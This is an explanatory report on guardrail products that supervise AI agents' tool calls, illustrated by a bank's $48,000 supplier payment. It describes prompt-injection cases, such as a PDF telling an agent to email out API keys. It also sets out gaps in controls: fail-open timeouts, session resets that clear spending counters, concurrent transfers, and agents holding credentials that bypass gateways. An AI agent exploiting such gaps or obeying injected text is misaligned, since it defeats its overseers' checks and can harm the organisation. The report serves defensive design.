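# Supervisory Guardrail Products for AI Agents in High-Stakes Decisions

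## What supervisory guardrails are and who buys them

A supervisory guardrail is a software component outside an AI agent that evaluates what the agent reads, writes or is about to do, and can allow an action, block it, change it or pass it to a person. Vendors offer these components to banks, insurers, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, often under other names. These include "guardian agent", which comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, and "integrity layer", a vendor term whose meaning vendors do not agree on. Companies want these products because they now let language models take actions as well as produce text, so a mistake can be a payment that has already left the account rather than a wrong sentence that somebody may or may not act on.

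### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools. The model itself only produces text, some of it in the form of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation, such as looking up a customer, writing to a database or sending an email. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then produces another call or a final answer. Proofpoint's *The Agent Integrity Framework* (2026), a white paper from a security vendor, notes that this cycle may repeat dozens of times for a single request. In its example, a user types that she wants to prepare for a meeting about a client account, and the agent queries the customer database, searches her email, checks the calendar and reads documents, although she named none of those steps. The ordered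 record of messages, tool calls and results in one task is the agent's trajectory.

Agents differ in how much they may do alone. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes Gartner's four levels: agents that only read data, agents that recommend actions for people to take, agents that act once a person has approved each action, and agents that act on their own while people review the exceptions. Read-only agents can still leak data or mislead their users, but the case for guardrails on actions gets stronger as agents gain autonomy.

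Text filters do not meet that need. A filter searches prompts for attacks and answers for private data or abuse, and a harmful tool call may contain none of these. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a guardrail written in the proof language Lean, distinguishes whether an action is well-formed from whether it is permitted. Permission may depend on the state of the company's records, earlier actions, what the user has seen, a prior authorisation, or whether the agent has already attempted the same operation. For example, a call to refund 80 dollars on an order may be correct on Monday, but an identical call on Tuesday would refund the customer twice. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes recent defences as moving beyond prompt filtering for this sort of reason, toward controlling tool calls while the agent runs.

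### Where the definition draws the line

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes runtime guardrails as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it executes. This report uses a somewhat wider definition because commercial products often check inputs and finished text as well. Both definitions require the guardrail to be separate from the agent and able to change what happens next.

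Training fails the separateness condition because it shapes what the model tends to do but provides no separate check when the model acts. The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation, also fails because it relies on the same model to follow it. After-the-fact monitoring is separate from the agent but happens only after the money has gone.

Ordinary access control is harder to distinguish from a supervisory guardrail, because it also sits outside the agent and blocks actions. But it can miss the misuse of legitimate permissions, as in Proofpoint's central scenario. A user has connected ChatGPT to her email and online files. She receives an email with a PDF attached, and page 17 contains an instruction to search the files for API keys (the credentials that programs use to log in to one another) and email them to a stranger. The agent follows the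 instruction while summarising the email. It has permission to read mail, open the files and send mail, so the permission check allows every step of the theft. Proofpoint calls this use of legitimate permissions for something outside the assigned task "semantic privilege escalation". Proofpoint chose the scenario to sell a remedy, but the reasoning is sound.

Guardrails can take more into account than access control does. A conventional permission check considers an identity and a resource, while a guardrail can also consider the amount, the recipient, the task and the steps that came before. The difference is one of degree, and researchers do not consistently distinguish the two terms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes systems that trace where a sensitive value in a tool call came from and others that search an agent's interaction history for forbidden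 patterns, both of which are guardrails by the definition above.

Three borderline products test the definition.

A dashboard that only records is not a guardrail. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would buy Fiddler AI, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent". The comparison is a good one, because a flight recorder helps investigators understand a crash but does not prevent it.

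A permission system with no AI in it can be a guardrail. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* (2026) describes a product whose policies run on Open Policy Agent, a policy engine (a program that uses explicit rules to decide whether an action is permitted). A customer can cap refunds, restrict who receives an email or limit an agent to trusted web addresses, and the application receives the verdict before the action runs. The product counts as a guardrail because it is separate and can change the outcome. However, the application has to block the action itself, so the guardrail depends on the code that acts on the verdict. The place in the software where an action waits for the verdict is called the enforcement point, and a product without one can only monitor, as a dashboard does.

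A second model that only advises an agent is not a guardrail if the agent may ignore it, but adding a way to block the agent's actions makes it one. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes guardrails, the guardrail can pass a tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent tries again. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, with the full history attached. An adviser can also form a guardrail together with an approval gate, where a person sees the adviser's opinion and must approve an action before it runs. How good that guardrail is depends on the person. Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, warns in ITPro that approvals degrade under time pressure and fatigue and then create a false sense of safety.

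### Gartner's guardian agents

Buyers will see Gartner's terms more often than the researchers'. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI", with three roles. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another system can follow up. Protectors automatically adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is working. Only protectors are clearly guardrails in the sense used here, though a reviewer also counts if it can hold content back. Monitors may not qualify, because a monitor "does not necessarily stop anything", as the vendor OneReach.ai concedes in *Guardian Agents*.

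Gartner followed in February 2026 with a Market Guide, a type of report that describes a young market without rating its vendors. The guide has limited distribution, and much of what circulates about it comes from companies it lists, including Orchid Security and Cato Networks. Orchid's article in The Hacker News quotes the short definition of guardian agents, which "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". Cato quotes a further line on their role in monitoring and blocking risky actions. Markup AI's *Who's Watching Your AI?* gives the longer definition, which describes them as a blend of AI governance and runtime controls. AGAT Software adds that they also oversee an agent's interactions with tools, data, other software and people.

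The guide names three groups of mandatory features. An unsigned summary that shares the guide's title, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, fills in what each contains:

- Visibility and traceability covers a catalogue of the organisation's agents, maps of what they connect to, an owner for each, and a tamper-evident log, a record built so that later changes to it show.
- Continuous assurance and evaluation means a running check on each agent's security, compliance and operational health.
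- Runtime inspection and enforcement compares actions and outputs with the agent's goals and the company's policies, and looks for anomalies.

According to the summary, the guide requires all three, so a product that only monitors would not qualify. If that reading is right, Gartner has narrowed its definition, since a product could qualify as a guardian agent by monitoring alone in 2025 but not in 2026. Vendors of monitoring products would then have a reason to quote the older text.

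Arcjet's fixed rules fit the plain definition of a guardrail better than they fit Gartner's term "guardian agent". Gartner's 2025 definition uses the word "AI-based", but the same press release includes deterministic evaluations, meaning checks by fixed rules, among the methods. The difference may be small in practice, since according to OneReach.ai a well-designed guardian agent handles most events by rule, without using a model.

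### Two vendors, two kinds of integrity

"Integrity layer" has no Gartner behind it, and two vendors show how far apart its uses lie.

Proofpoint defines Agent Integrity as the assurance that an agent stays within its intended purpose, permissions and expected behaviour across every interaction. The white paper divides this into five pillars: whether actions match the request, whether someone can trace each action to a user and an agent, whether the agent behaves as it usually does, whether the audit trail is complete, and whether the organisation can explain all this to a regulator. Proofpoint admits that the term is missing from most security frameworks and analyst research, and argues that it belongs there.

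The Integrity Protocol, a patent-pending product by a fire-service lieutenant with no formal coding background, uses "integrity" to mean sound reasoning. Its system takes in information, puts it in context, draws inferences and reconciles them into one assessment. Between these stages, a gate applies 17 rules, such as that correlation is not causation, a single data point is not a trend, and confidence must match the evidence. In the developer's main example, an early stage of a system that tracks oil prices produced the claim that crude had breached a critical threshold of $95 when the price was $94.35, and the gate removed the claim. By the developer's own figures, the gate has made more than 4,800 such catches, and serious violations have fallen from 8.66% to 4.61%. The product's site describes the gate both as deterministic and as a different model from the one under review, which are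 hard to reconcile.

Each product would miss the other's case. In the oil example, the agent did its assigned job with data it was entitled to use, so a check on purpose and permission would flag nothing. In the PDF example, the theft need not involve any bad inference about evidence, and none of the 17 rules, as the site groups them, concerns whether an agent should be sending the email at all. A buyer learns almost nothing from the word "integrity" unless the vendor specifies what the agent is supposed to be faithful to.

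### High stakes, and the errors a guardrail makes

Irreversibility is the main thing that makes a decision high-stakes, because an error found later can't be undone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats approval gates for irreversible actions as a pragmatic control in high-stakes settings, though they raise costs and slow responses. The size of the possible harm also matters, including small harms that an agent repeats thousands of times. So does legal duty to the person affected. A bank that declines a loan, or an insurer that rejects a claim, may owe that person reasons or a way to contest the result, even when the sum is small and the error easy to correct. A wrong payoff figure (the amount a borrower must pay to settle a loan) can cause harm once a borrower relies on it, and Deloitte sketches guardian agents for loan operations that check these figures and generated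 replies.

Guardrails can miss bad actions and stop harmless ones, and four measures help describe how often. Suppose an agent proposes ten payments, of which two are bad. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 20%. The guardrail flags three payments, one of the bad ones and two of the eight harmless ones. Its recall, the share of bad cases it flags, is one in two, or 50%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is two in eight, or 25%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, is one in three. Precision falls as the base rate falls. If only two payments in a thousand were bad, the same guardrail would raise about 250 false alarms for each bad payment it caught.

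### Platform guardrails, independent guardrails and their buyers

Companies that run agent platforms now build guardrails into them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) lists access controls in Microsoft's Agent 365, investigation tools in Defender, and data protection in Purview that can block sensitive material before an agent processes it. Much of this was still in preview in June. By October Microsoft had also adopted Gartner's term "Guardian Agents." The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes these as meant to watch and moderate every action of every agent.

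An independent guardrail comes from a firm that does not run the platform. Orchid Security, which sells such products, makes the case for buying one in The Hacker News. It argues, citing Gartner, that a cloud provider can supervise agents inside its own system but loses control once they call tools or hand over tasks elsewhere. However, providers can detect some agents made by other companies. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents for AI agent monitoring*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Defender can find up to 60 types of agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This weakens the case for independent guardrails but does not remove it, because finding another company's agent is easier than stopping it.

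It also matters what an "independent" guardrail is independent of. UA.News also reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks tools outside the control of AI model developers should monitor agents. Microsoft's own guardrail can meet that standard when the agent runs on another company's model, but can still fail Orchid's test because Microsoft owns the platform.

Few customers are named, and the names come from vendors. The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* lists the insurer Lemonade and the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet as customers of Rein Security, whose product blocks harmful actions at the point of execution. Acquisitions of vendors by larger companies are much better documented. TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection* (2025) describes a trend of established security vendors absorbing specialists,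 and IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) quotes the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan making the same observation. Later deals appear in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026), Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*.

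| Buyer | Specialist | Timing | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2025 | – | *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | – | *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | agreed September 2025 | – | TechRepublic |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | before late September 2026 | – | Globes |
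| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | – | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Upwind | Aegis | September 2026 | about $30 million in shares | Globes |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | agreed November 2026 | about $400 million | Asianet Newsable |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | agreed November 2026 | about $95 million | Asianet Newsable |

These sums are weak evidence that the products work. Aegis reportedly had no customers or revenue when Upwind bought it, nine months after its founding. Dreadnode attacks models and agents before release to find their weaknesses, which is testing rather than supervision. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) notes that both of CrowdStrike's November deals have yet to close, and that the integrations CrowdStrike announced are plans, not independent evidence of effectiveness.

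Acquisitions can also affect a guardrail's independence from agent platforms. A guardrail bought by a general security firm usually stays independent, even if it integrates with one of these platforms, as CrowdStrike's does with Amazon's. But Anaconda, which bought Enkrypt AI, sells a platform for building AI software, so customers who chose Enkrypt for its independence from such platforms have lost that benefit.

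## How the products check an agent's action

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice for $48,000 from the firm that services the bank's cash machines, looks the firm up in the supplier records, and proposes a payment to the account listed there. A clerk changed that account number last week after receiving an email that said the supplier had switched banks. The email may have been genuine, or it may have come from a criminal posing as the supplier, which is a common fraud. Nothing in the payment request shows which.

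A fully equipped guardrail would handle the request in nine steps:

1. An enforcement point intercepts the tool call and holds it.
2. Software normalises the call, which means converting it into a standard record.
3. The guardrail looks up who is asking and what they may do.
4. A policy engine checks the record against explicit rules.
5. A guard model or a model judge assesses what the rules leave open.
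6. The guardrail returns a verdict: allow, block, modify or escalate.
7. If the payment may go ahead, the guardrail issues a short-lived credential for it.
8. The payment system executes the payment.
9. The guardrail writes a log entry.

Each product described here covers some of these steps. Information about the products comes mostly from vendors' documentation, technical papers and open-source projects, which show what people have built but not how well it works.

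### Intercepting the call

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, enforces its policies for agents in a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), its policy service became generally available in March 2026 and evaluates each request before the gateway passes it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains this placement by arguing that a control belongs in the ordinary software that has to carry out whatever the model proposes.

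A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the bank's agent also has a login for the payment system, it can pay the supplier without the gateway receiving the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does not prevent this. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in point where software checks a call against a policy before running it.

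Before each tool call, an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio contacts a separate detection service and waits for a reply. The service may be Microsoft Defender, as Microsoft (2026) describes, or a program from the customer or another vendor. It has one second to reply. Microsoft tells developers that if the service does not reply in time, the agent treats the call as allowed and runs the tool.

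That default is awkward for a bank because a detection service that is overloaded, or that an attacker has slowed down, would let every payment through. An administrator may be able to change it, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. A Microsoft page still in preview describes a setting that blocks actions on errors and timeouts, but a note further down mentions only allowing them. A guide from an independent vendor, Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, supports the first description. The bank could settle the question by choosing the blocking setting, switching off the detection service and trying a payment. It should also confirm what kind of agent it has, because Copilot Studio skips the check for its older "classic" agents.

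### Normalising the request and identifying the caller

Different tools describe a payment in different ways, so the guardrail first needs a common format. AWS reduces each request to a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and the inputs to the call. Copilot Studio sends a much fuller record, which includes the user's message, recent chat, the results of earlier tools, a description of the tool to be called and the exact values the agent would pass to it.

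Normalising fails when a field does not mean what the rule's writer assumed. If one payment tool uses dollars and another uses cents, a cap of 50,000 means $50,000 for the first and $500 for the second. AWS generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and checks every rule against it. This catches a rule that refers to a missing field, but not one that assumes the wrong unit, because the number is still valid under the schema.

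The identity lookup separates facts the model can write from facts it cannot. In one AWS example, a retailer's agent may give bulk discounts to top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, so the model cannot invent it, while the quantity comes from the model's tool call. The bank should likewise take the agent's role, and the employee it works for, from the login system. If the tool call contains a field reading "approved by the finance director", the guardrail should ignore it, because the model filled it in.

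AWS also uses identity to hide tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny. The payment agent's list can therefore omit a tool for editing supplier records, which makes the agent less likely to try it.

### Policy engines

In plain pseudocode, one rule for the bank's policy engine might read:

```
PERMIT pay_supplier
  WHEN  the caller's role is "supplier-payments agent"
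  AND   amount <= 50,000
  AND   to_account = the account that a supplier lookup
        returned in this session, within the last hour
```

The first two conditions resemble a refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* that names a user and caps the amount. AWS customers write such rules in Cedar, an open-source language. The third condition follows AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, which uses it to stop an agent from sending money to an account number the agent made up. The engine denies a request unless at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. AWS stresses that identical requests always get the same decision, which is not true of a language model.

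The $48,000 payment meets all three conditions. The lookup returned the account that the clerk had entered, and the agent used it. A policy engine can check whether the account number in the payment matches the one on file, but it cannot check whether the account on file belongs to the supplier.

People also write rules that do not match what they meant. For example, the stated requirement for AWS's refund rule is that refunds must be $500 or less, but the rule requires an amount below $500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's automated checks on new rules look for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or conflict with each other. This rule does none of those things, so somebody would have to compare it with the requirement to notice the mistake.

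Plain Cedar rules also depend only on the current request. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as stateless, so it has the same limit. Neither can take into account whether the bank has already paid an invoice unless another program supplies that information.

AWS therefore built a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows a rule that permits a share sale only if someone approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. A similar payment rule would require an approval for the same supplier, account and amount.

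Dogwood has limits that matter for payments. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, so it would miss a duplicate invoice that arrives the following week. It also covers only one session. The caller supplies the session identifier, and AWS warns that a determined caller can reset a count by starting a new session. An agent with a cap of $60,000 a day could pay $48,000 in one session and another $48,000 in a second session the same day. A rule that requires two approvals doesn't check that they come from different people, so one manager could satisfy it by approving twice.

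Agents often make several tool calls at once, and InfoQ (2026) notes that a rule that looks correct for sequential calls can fail when calls overlap. AWS's rule for single-use approvals appears to have this weakness. It permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the approval. If an agent sends two transfers at the same moment, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both could pass. Counting requests instead of completed transfers would not easily fix this, because each request would count itself and be blocked. According to InfoQ, AWS also acknowledges that checks can slow down as the event log grows and that its formal analysis tools do not work on rules about history.

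Researchers have built similar rule systems. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, describes AgentSpec as a language for defining triggers, predicates (the conditions to test) and enforcement actions. For the bank, the trigger could be a call to the payment tool, the predicate a change of bank details within the past 30 days, and the enforcement action a pause until a person has reviewed the payment. That rule would catch the suspicious payment, but only if somebody had thought to write it in advance.

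### Guard models

A guard model scores text for particular kinds of content. AWS added such models to its policy service in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), they check the input and output of each gateway call for problems such as exposed personal data and prompt injection, meaning text planted to redirect an agent.

A rule then turns the score into a decision. In one AWS example, the rule forbids a call when the model's confidence that a message is violent exceeds 0.7. The customer chooses the cutoff. Raising it stops fewer harmless messages but lets more bad ones through.

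Guard models have the most trouble with harmful actions expressed in ordinary words. Hidden text in an invoice telling the agent to ignore its instructions and pay somebody else gives a guard model something to detect. But an email about a new bank account looks like normal business correspondence even when a criminal wrote it, and the payment request contains little besides two account numbers and an amount.

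The model also reads only the fields that a rule passes to it. One AWS example scans a field called "body" for account numbers before permitting a transfer, but the transfer tool in the same guide has no such field. A customer would have to adapt the example before using it.

### Model judges

A model judge can consider more than a guard model because it is a general language model working from written instructions. The guardrail gives it the bank's policy, the task, the trajectory so far and the proposed call, and the judge returns a verdict with reasons. A good judge might detect that the supplier's account changed last week, that an email prompted the change and that this is the first payment since. It could then recommend that somebody phone the supplier, even if no rule covers that combination.

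Copilot Studio's interface sends much of the material a judge would need. It also imposes the one-second limit, and by default Copilot Studio allows the payment if the judge takes longer.

Judges share the weaknesses of the agents they check. AWS refuses to trust an agent's model partly because language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data. A judge has the same problem, so wording in an invoice that misled the agent may also mislead the judge, especially if both run on the same model. A judge may also give different answers when asked twice about the same payment.

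Two research designs use checks that are easier to inspect than a judge's verdict. According to Misra and colleagues' summary, GuardAgent turns plain-language requests into executable checks, while ShieldAgent builds verifiable representations of policies and checks an agent's trajectory against them. Similarly, AWS offers a way to write rules in which a model drafts Cedar rules from an English description and automated tools test the draft.

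The risk then moves to the translation. A manager might write "no payments to anyone new without sign-off", and the model might turn this into a rule about new suppliers. The cash-machine firm is an old supplier with a new account, so the payment to it would pass. The rule would be valid, and automated tests for contradictions would not flag it.

### Checks on stated reasoning

Agents can give a reason for each action, and some guardrails check whether the action fits the reason. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, build this into a prototype for managing cloud servers. The model submits a structured proposal *i* with a justification *J*. The control layer then applies two tests, and the proposal must pass both:

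E = E_policy(i, s, P) ∧ E_consistency(i, J, ŝ)

Here *P* is the set of policies, *s* is the true state of the system, and *ŝ* is a reduced version without identifying details. The model works only with *ŝ*. In the bank's case, it would propose to pay "supplier 17", and the control layer would fill in the real account number after approval. A number printed on a forged invoice would then have no direct path into the payment. In He and Yu's own benchmark, the policy test stopped 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency test stopped the rest.

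The model also writes the stated reason for its action, and that reason can be true while leaving out what matters. In Microsoft's sample request for developers, an agent tries to email a customer, and its recorded thought is "User wants to notify customer". The thought is accurate, but the email also carries a blind copy to hacker@evil.com. A guardrail has to check every input to catch this, and Microsoft's sample reply blocks the email because of the blind-copy field. The supplier payment would do even better on a consistency test, because "paying a valid invoice to the account on file" describes it exactly.

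Vendors use the same data differently. Zenity, an independent vendor, says it analyses the agent's reasoning along with the rest of the Copilot Studio record. CrowdStrike's AIDR, which Pangea's guide covers, also receives the reasoning but analyses only the tool's name and inputs.

### Behavioural anomaly detection

An anomaly detector compares what an agent is doing with what it or similar agents usually do. Pro2Guard, a research design that He and Yu summarise, uses the agent's current behaviour to estimate the chance that it will reach an unsafe state. It does this by modelling the behaviour as a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

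Suppose past records show that after a supplier's bank details change, somebody phones the supplier before the next payment in 70% of cases. If the unchecked 30% all count as unsafe, and 5% of the phone checks also fail to prevent an unsafe payment, the chance of an unsafe payment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%. If the bank has set the guardrail to intervene above 10%, the guardrail will do so before the agent proposes any payment.

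This is the first automatic method here that would flag the $48,000 payment without a specific rule or a perceptive judge. It would also flag every honest supplier that changes banks, because it detects unusual behaviour, which is often harmless. Missing a fraudulent payment is more dangerous, because later payments to the same account then start to look normal. The method is also weakest in the first weeks after an agent is installed, when there is little or no history to compare its actions with.

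### The order of the checks and the time they take

Products generally start with checks that take little compute. In *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point*, Netskope, a security vendor that works with AWS, describes a policy engine that decides whether the agent may make the call, followed by guardrails that inspect the content.

The page *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* gives a median time of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. He and Yu report that their control layer adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds. They also cite 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls and signing a record of each decision. These figures cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the products, but all are well below Copilot Studio's limit of 1,000 milliseconds.

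A model judge has to read the trajectory and write an answer, which can take seconds. If rules check every call in *r* milliseconds and a share *q* of calls goes on to a judge that takes *j* milliseconds, the average delay per call is *r* + *qj*. With *r* = 10, *j* = 2,000 and *q* = 5%, that is 110 milliseconds. A two-second delay matters little for a $48,000 payment, but an agent that makes 50 tool calls in a task would lose 100 seconds if the judge reviewed every one.

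The drawback of this saving is that the suspicious payment, which satisfies the rules, reaches the judge only if another rule sends it there, such as one covering all payments above $10,000. Whoever chooses those criteria has to predict which permitted actions deserve a second look, and the judge won't review any they fail to predict.

### Verdicts

For the supplier payment, the best verdict is to escalate. Blocking it outright could leave an honest firm unpaid, and the guardrail can't modify the payment correctly until somebody knows which account is right. Misra and colleagues treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. In their framework, authority can shrink during a task, but a claim in the model's output that it needs more authority can't expand it.

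Not every product can return all four verdicts. AWS's policy engine can only allow or deny an action. To escalate, the bank would deny the first attempt, have a person record an approval through a separate tool, and let the agent try again under a rule like the one for share sales. Copilot Studio also accepts only an allow or a block, which limits what AIDR can do there. A customer can set up an AIDR rule that removes sensitive data from a request, but the interface can't return the altered version, so AIDR reports the finding and allows the original request with the sensitive data still in it.

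Gateways that handle the text themselves have more options. Redpanda lets customers record a match without intervening, block the request, or anonymise sensitive information.

### Credentials, execution and the log

Suppose an employee phones the supplier on its old number, confirms that it has changed banks, and approves the payment. The guardrail still has to make sure the agent sends the payment the employee approved.

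An action-scoped signed token limits the guardrail's approval to one specific action. For a payment, the token is a short message that states the payee's account, the amount, an expiry time perhaps a minute away and a number valid for one use. The guardrail signs it with a private cryptographic key, and the payment system checks the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changes the account number, the payment no longer matches the token. If the agent submits the token twice, the payment system recognises the number and refuses the second payment. The token gives no protection if the payment system also accepts an ordinary login, because the agent can then pay without a token. It also proves only that the guardrail approved the payment, so a mistaken approval still produces a valid token.

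Vendors' designs do not always go this far. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE, 2026) presents an AWS design for a data service in which the gateway replaces the caller's token before the rule check. The new token is limited to a single tenant (one customer organisation), but it covers that tenant's data instead of one action, so a thief who obtained it could make other requests for the same tenant. Netskope describes another protection, in which AWS's gateway itself adds the login for the outside service. An agent that never holds the payment system's password cannot use it to bypass the gateway.

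The payment system then moves the money, and the guardrail records what happened. In He and Yu's design, each log entry contains the proposal, justification, verdict and action, plus a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's data. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

### Delivery models

What a product can check depends on where the vendor installs it. Gartner's Market Guide distinguishes several delivery models, and the vendor Orchid Security comments on each in The Hacker News. The table is based on Orchid's account.

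| Delivery model | What it covers | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone platform | Logs and events from many systems | Often little, since many such platforms mainly observe | Harm that happens before anyone responds |
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, from many agents | Calls before they reach a tool | Calls that take another route |
| In-line module | Activity inside one platform | Actions on that platform, with little delay | Agents on other platforms |
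| Orchestration extension | Workflows that one coordinating system runs | Steps in those workflows | Agents outside the coordinating system |
| Hybrid | Local activity, with further analysis in the cloud | Local actions, with less delay than a distant service | Complexity |

AWS's policy service is a gateway, which works well for a single payment because the request stops at one place. Longer chains of steps are harder to check. AWS's history rules, which take earlier steps into account, require the gateway and all its targets to be in the same AWS account and region. If a request also passes through a bank's own server, the bank has to write code that forwards an identifying header so that the rules can connect the steps before and after that server.

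Defender's protection of Copilot Studio agents behaves like an in-line module because it applies inside the platform where the agent runs. AIDR and Zenity can check these agents only through the connection that Microsoft provides, and Orchid warns that such connections are still immature across the industry. Microsoft's connection runs before a tool call but not after it, so AIDR cannot scan what a tool returns. If the supplier lookup returned a record with planted instructions, the agent would read them before AIDR received the record. Copilot Studio would include the record in its next request to AIDR, but AIDR does not analyse that part of the request.

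The practical argument for the independent layer that Orchid sells is coverage. A bank with agents on three platforms would need either three in-line modules or one gateway that all three platforms use. If it used a gateway, it would also have to close every other route to the payment system.

### Keeping the guardrail out of the agent's reach

An agent can disable any guardrail it can access, so designers put the guardrail's program, settings and credentials where the agent cannot access them.

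OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip company NVIDIA, runs each agent in its own sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. NVIDIA says the system applies the rules to this environment instead of relying on instructions to the model. All outbound traffic goes through a proxy, a program that relays network connections, and the agent's process cannot change it or turn it off. According to NVIDIA, the proxy checks both the destination and the program making the connection. The bank could therefore let one approved program contact the payment system but block a script that the agent had just written.

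The proxy runs inside the sandbox but outside the agent's process, so the protection depends on the boundary between the proxy and that process. NVIDIA adds controls in the operating system's kernel, the part that governs all other programs. NVIDIA also outlines a wider reference design that includes enforcement in a separate chip, where it should be harder for software on the main processor to interfere.

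PolicyLayer, which sells a competing approach, argues that Microsoft's freely licensed Agent Governance Toolkit attaches to the software framework that runs the agent. If so, the toolkit would enforce its rules from inside the agent's own runtime, and only if developers had added the right code. That would be a serious weakness if the agent can edit or restart its own program, but a smaller one if it can only call a fixed list of tools. PolicyLayer also claims that the toolkit does not work with MCP, but Microsoft presents it as a way to control MCP tools, so this claim may be out of date.

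Isolation has to cover credentials as well as programs. If the payment system accepts a password that the agent can find in a file, the agent can make the payment without going through the guardrail.

### Controls on the guardrail itself

Anyone who can edit a guardrail's rules can also defeat it by permitting any payment. Copilot Studio lets only users with a particular administrator role connect or configure a detection service. OpenShell keeps its rules in a single text file, and NVIDIA recommends reviewing changes to that file the same way as software changes. OpenShell also logs each connection it refuses, with the destination, the program and the reason.

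Reviewers can easily misread a change to a rule. Suppose the bank permits supplier payments unless the bank details changed in the past 30 days, and somebody adds "and the amount exceeds $100,000" to the exception. The rule now blocks fewer payments, so the $48,000 payment to a changed account goes through, even though the added condition looks like an extra restriction. AWS gives a similar example and has a tool that compares the old and new rules and reports that the new set is more permissive. But administrators can choose to ignore such warnings when they create a rule, and one of AWS's own sample commands ignores them all.

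A guardrail can also run without enforcing anything. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but lets every request proceed, and advises customers to test rules there first. This is sensible because a faulty rule could halt all the bank's payments. But a company may forget to turn on enforcement afterwards, so an auditor should check the mode as well as the rules.

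When an administrator adds or changes one of AWS's history rules, the service ends the sessions in progress, and the agent starts again with an empty history. If the agent had already spent most of its daily limit, the running total would return to zero.

A guardrail also creates another store of confidential information. A detection service for Copilot Studio receives users' messages, chat history and the results of earlier tool calls, and Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process or store this data in another region. AIDR can log the latest message, the conversation and the tool inputs. For the supplier payment, a security vendor's records would also contain the account number, the amount and perhaps the email about the new bank.

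## How the products are fitted to regulated work

If the $48,000 supplier payment turns out to have gone to a criminal, the bank's supervisors may ask who was responsible for checking it and what records the bank kept. Vendors sell risk tiers, approval gates and tamper-evident logs partly to answer such questions. These features draw on both binding law and unenforceable guidance. The most detailed of these texts, the EU's AI Act, does not yet apply to the systems discussed here.

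### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding across the European Union, but its rules on oversight and logging cover only AI systems classed as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main fields, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness also counts. An agent that helps decide on personal loans would therefore normally be covered. The agent that pays the bank's suppliers probably would not, despite the sums involved, because it makes no decision about a person.

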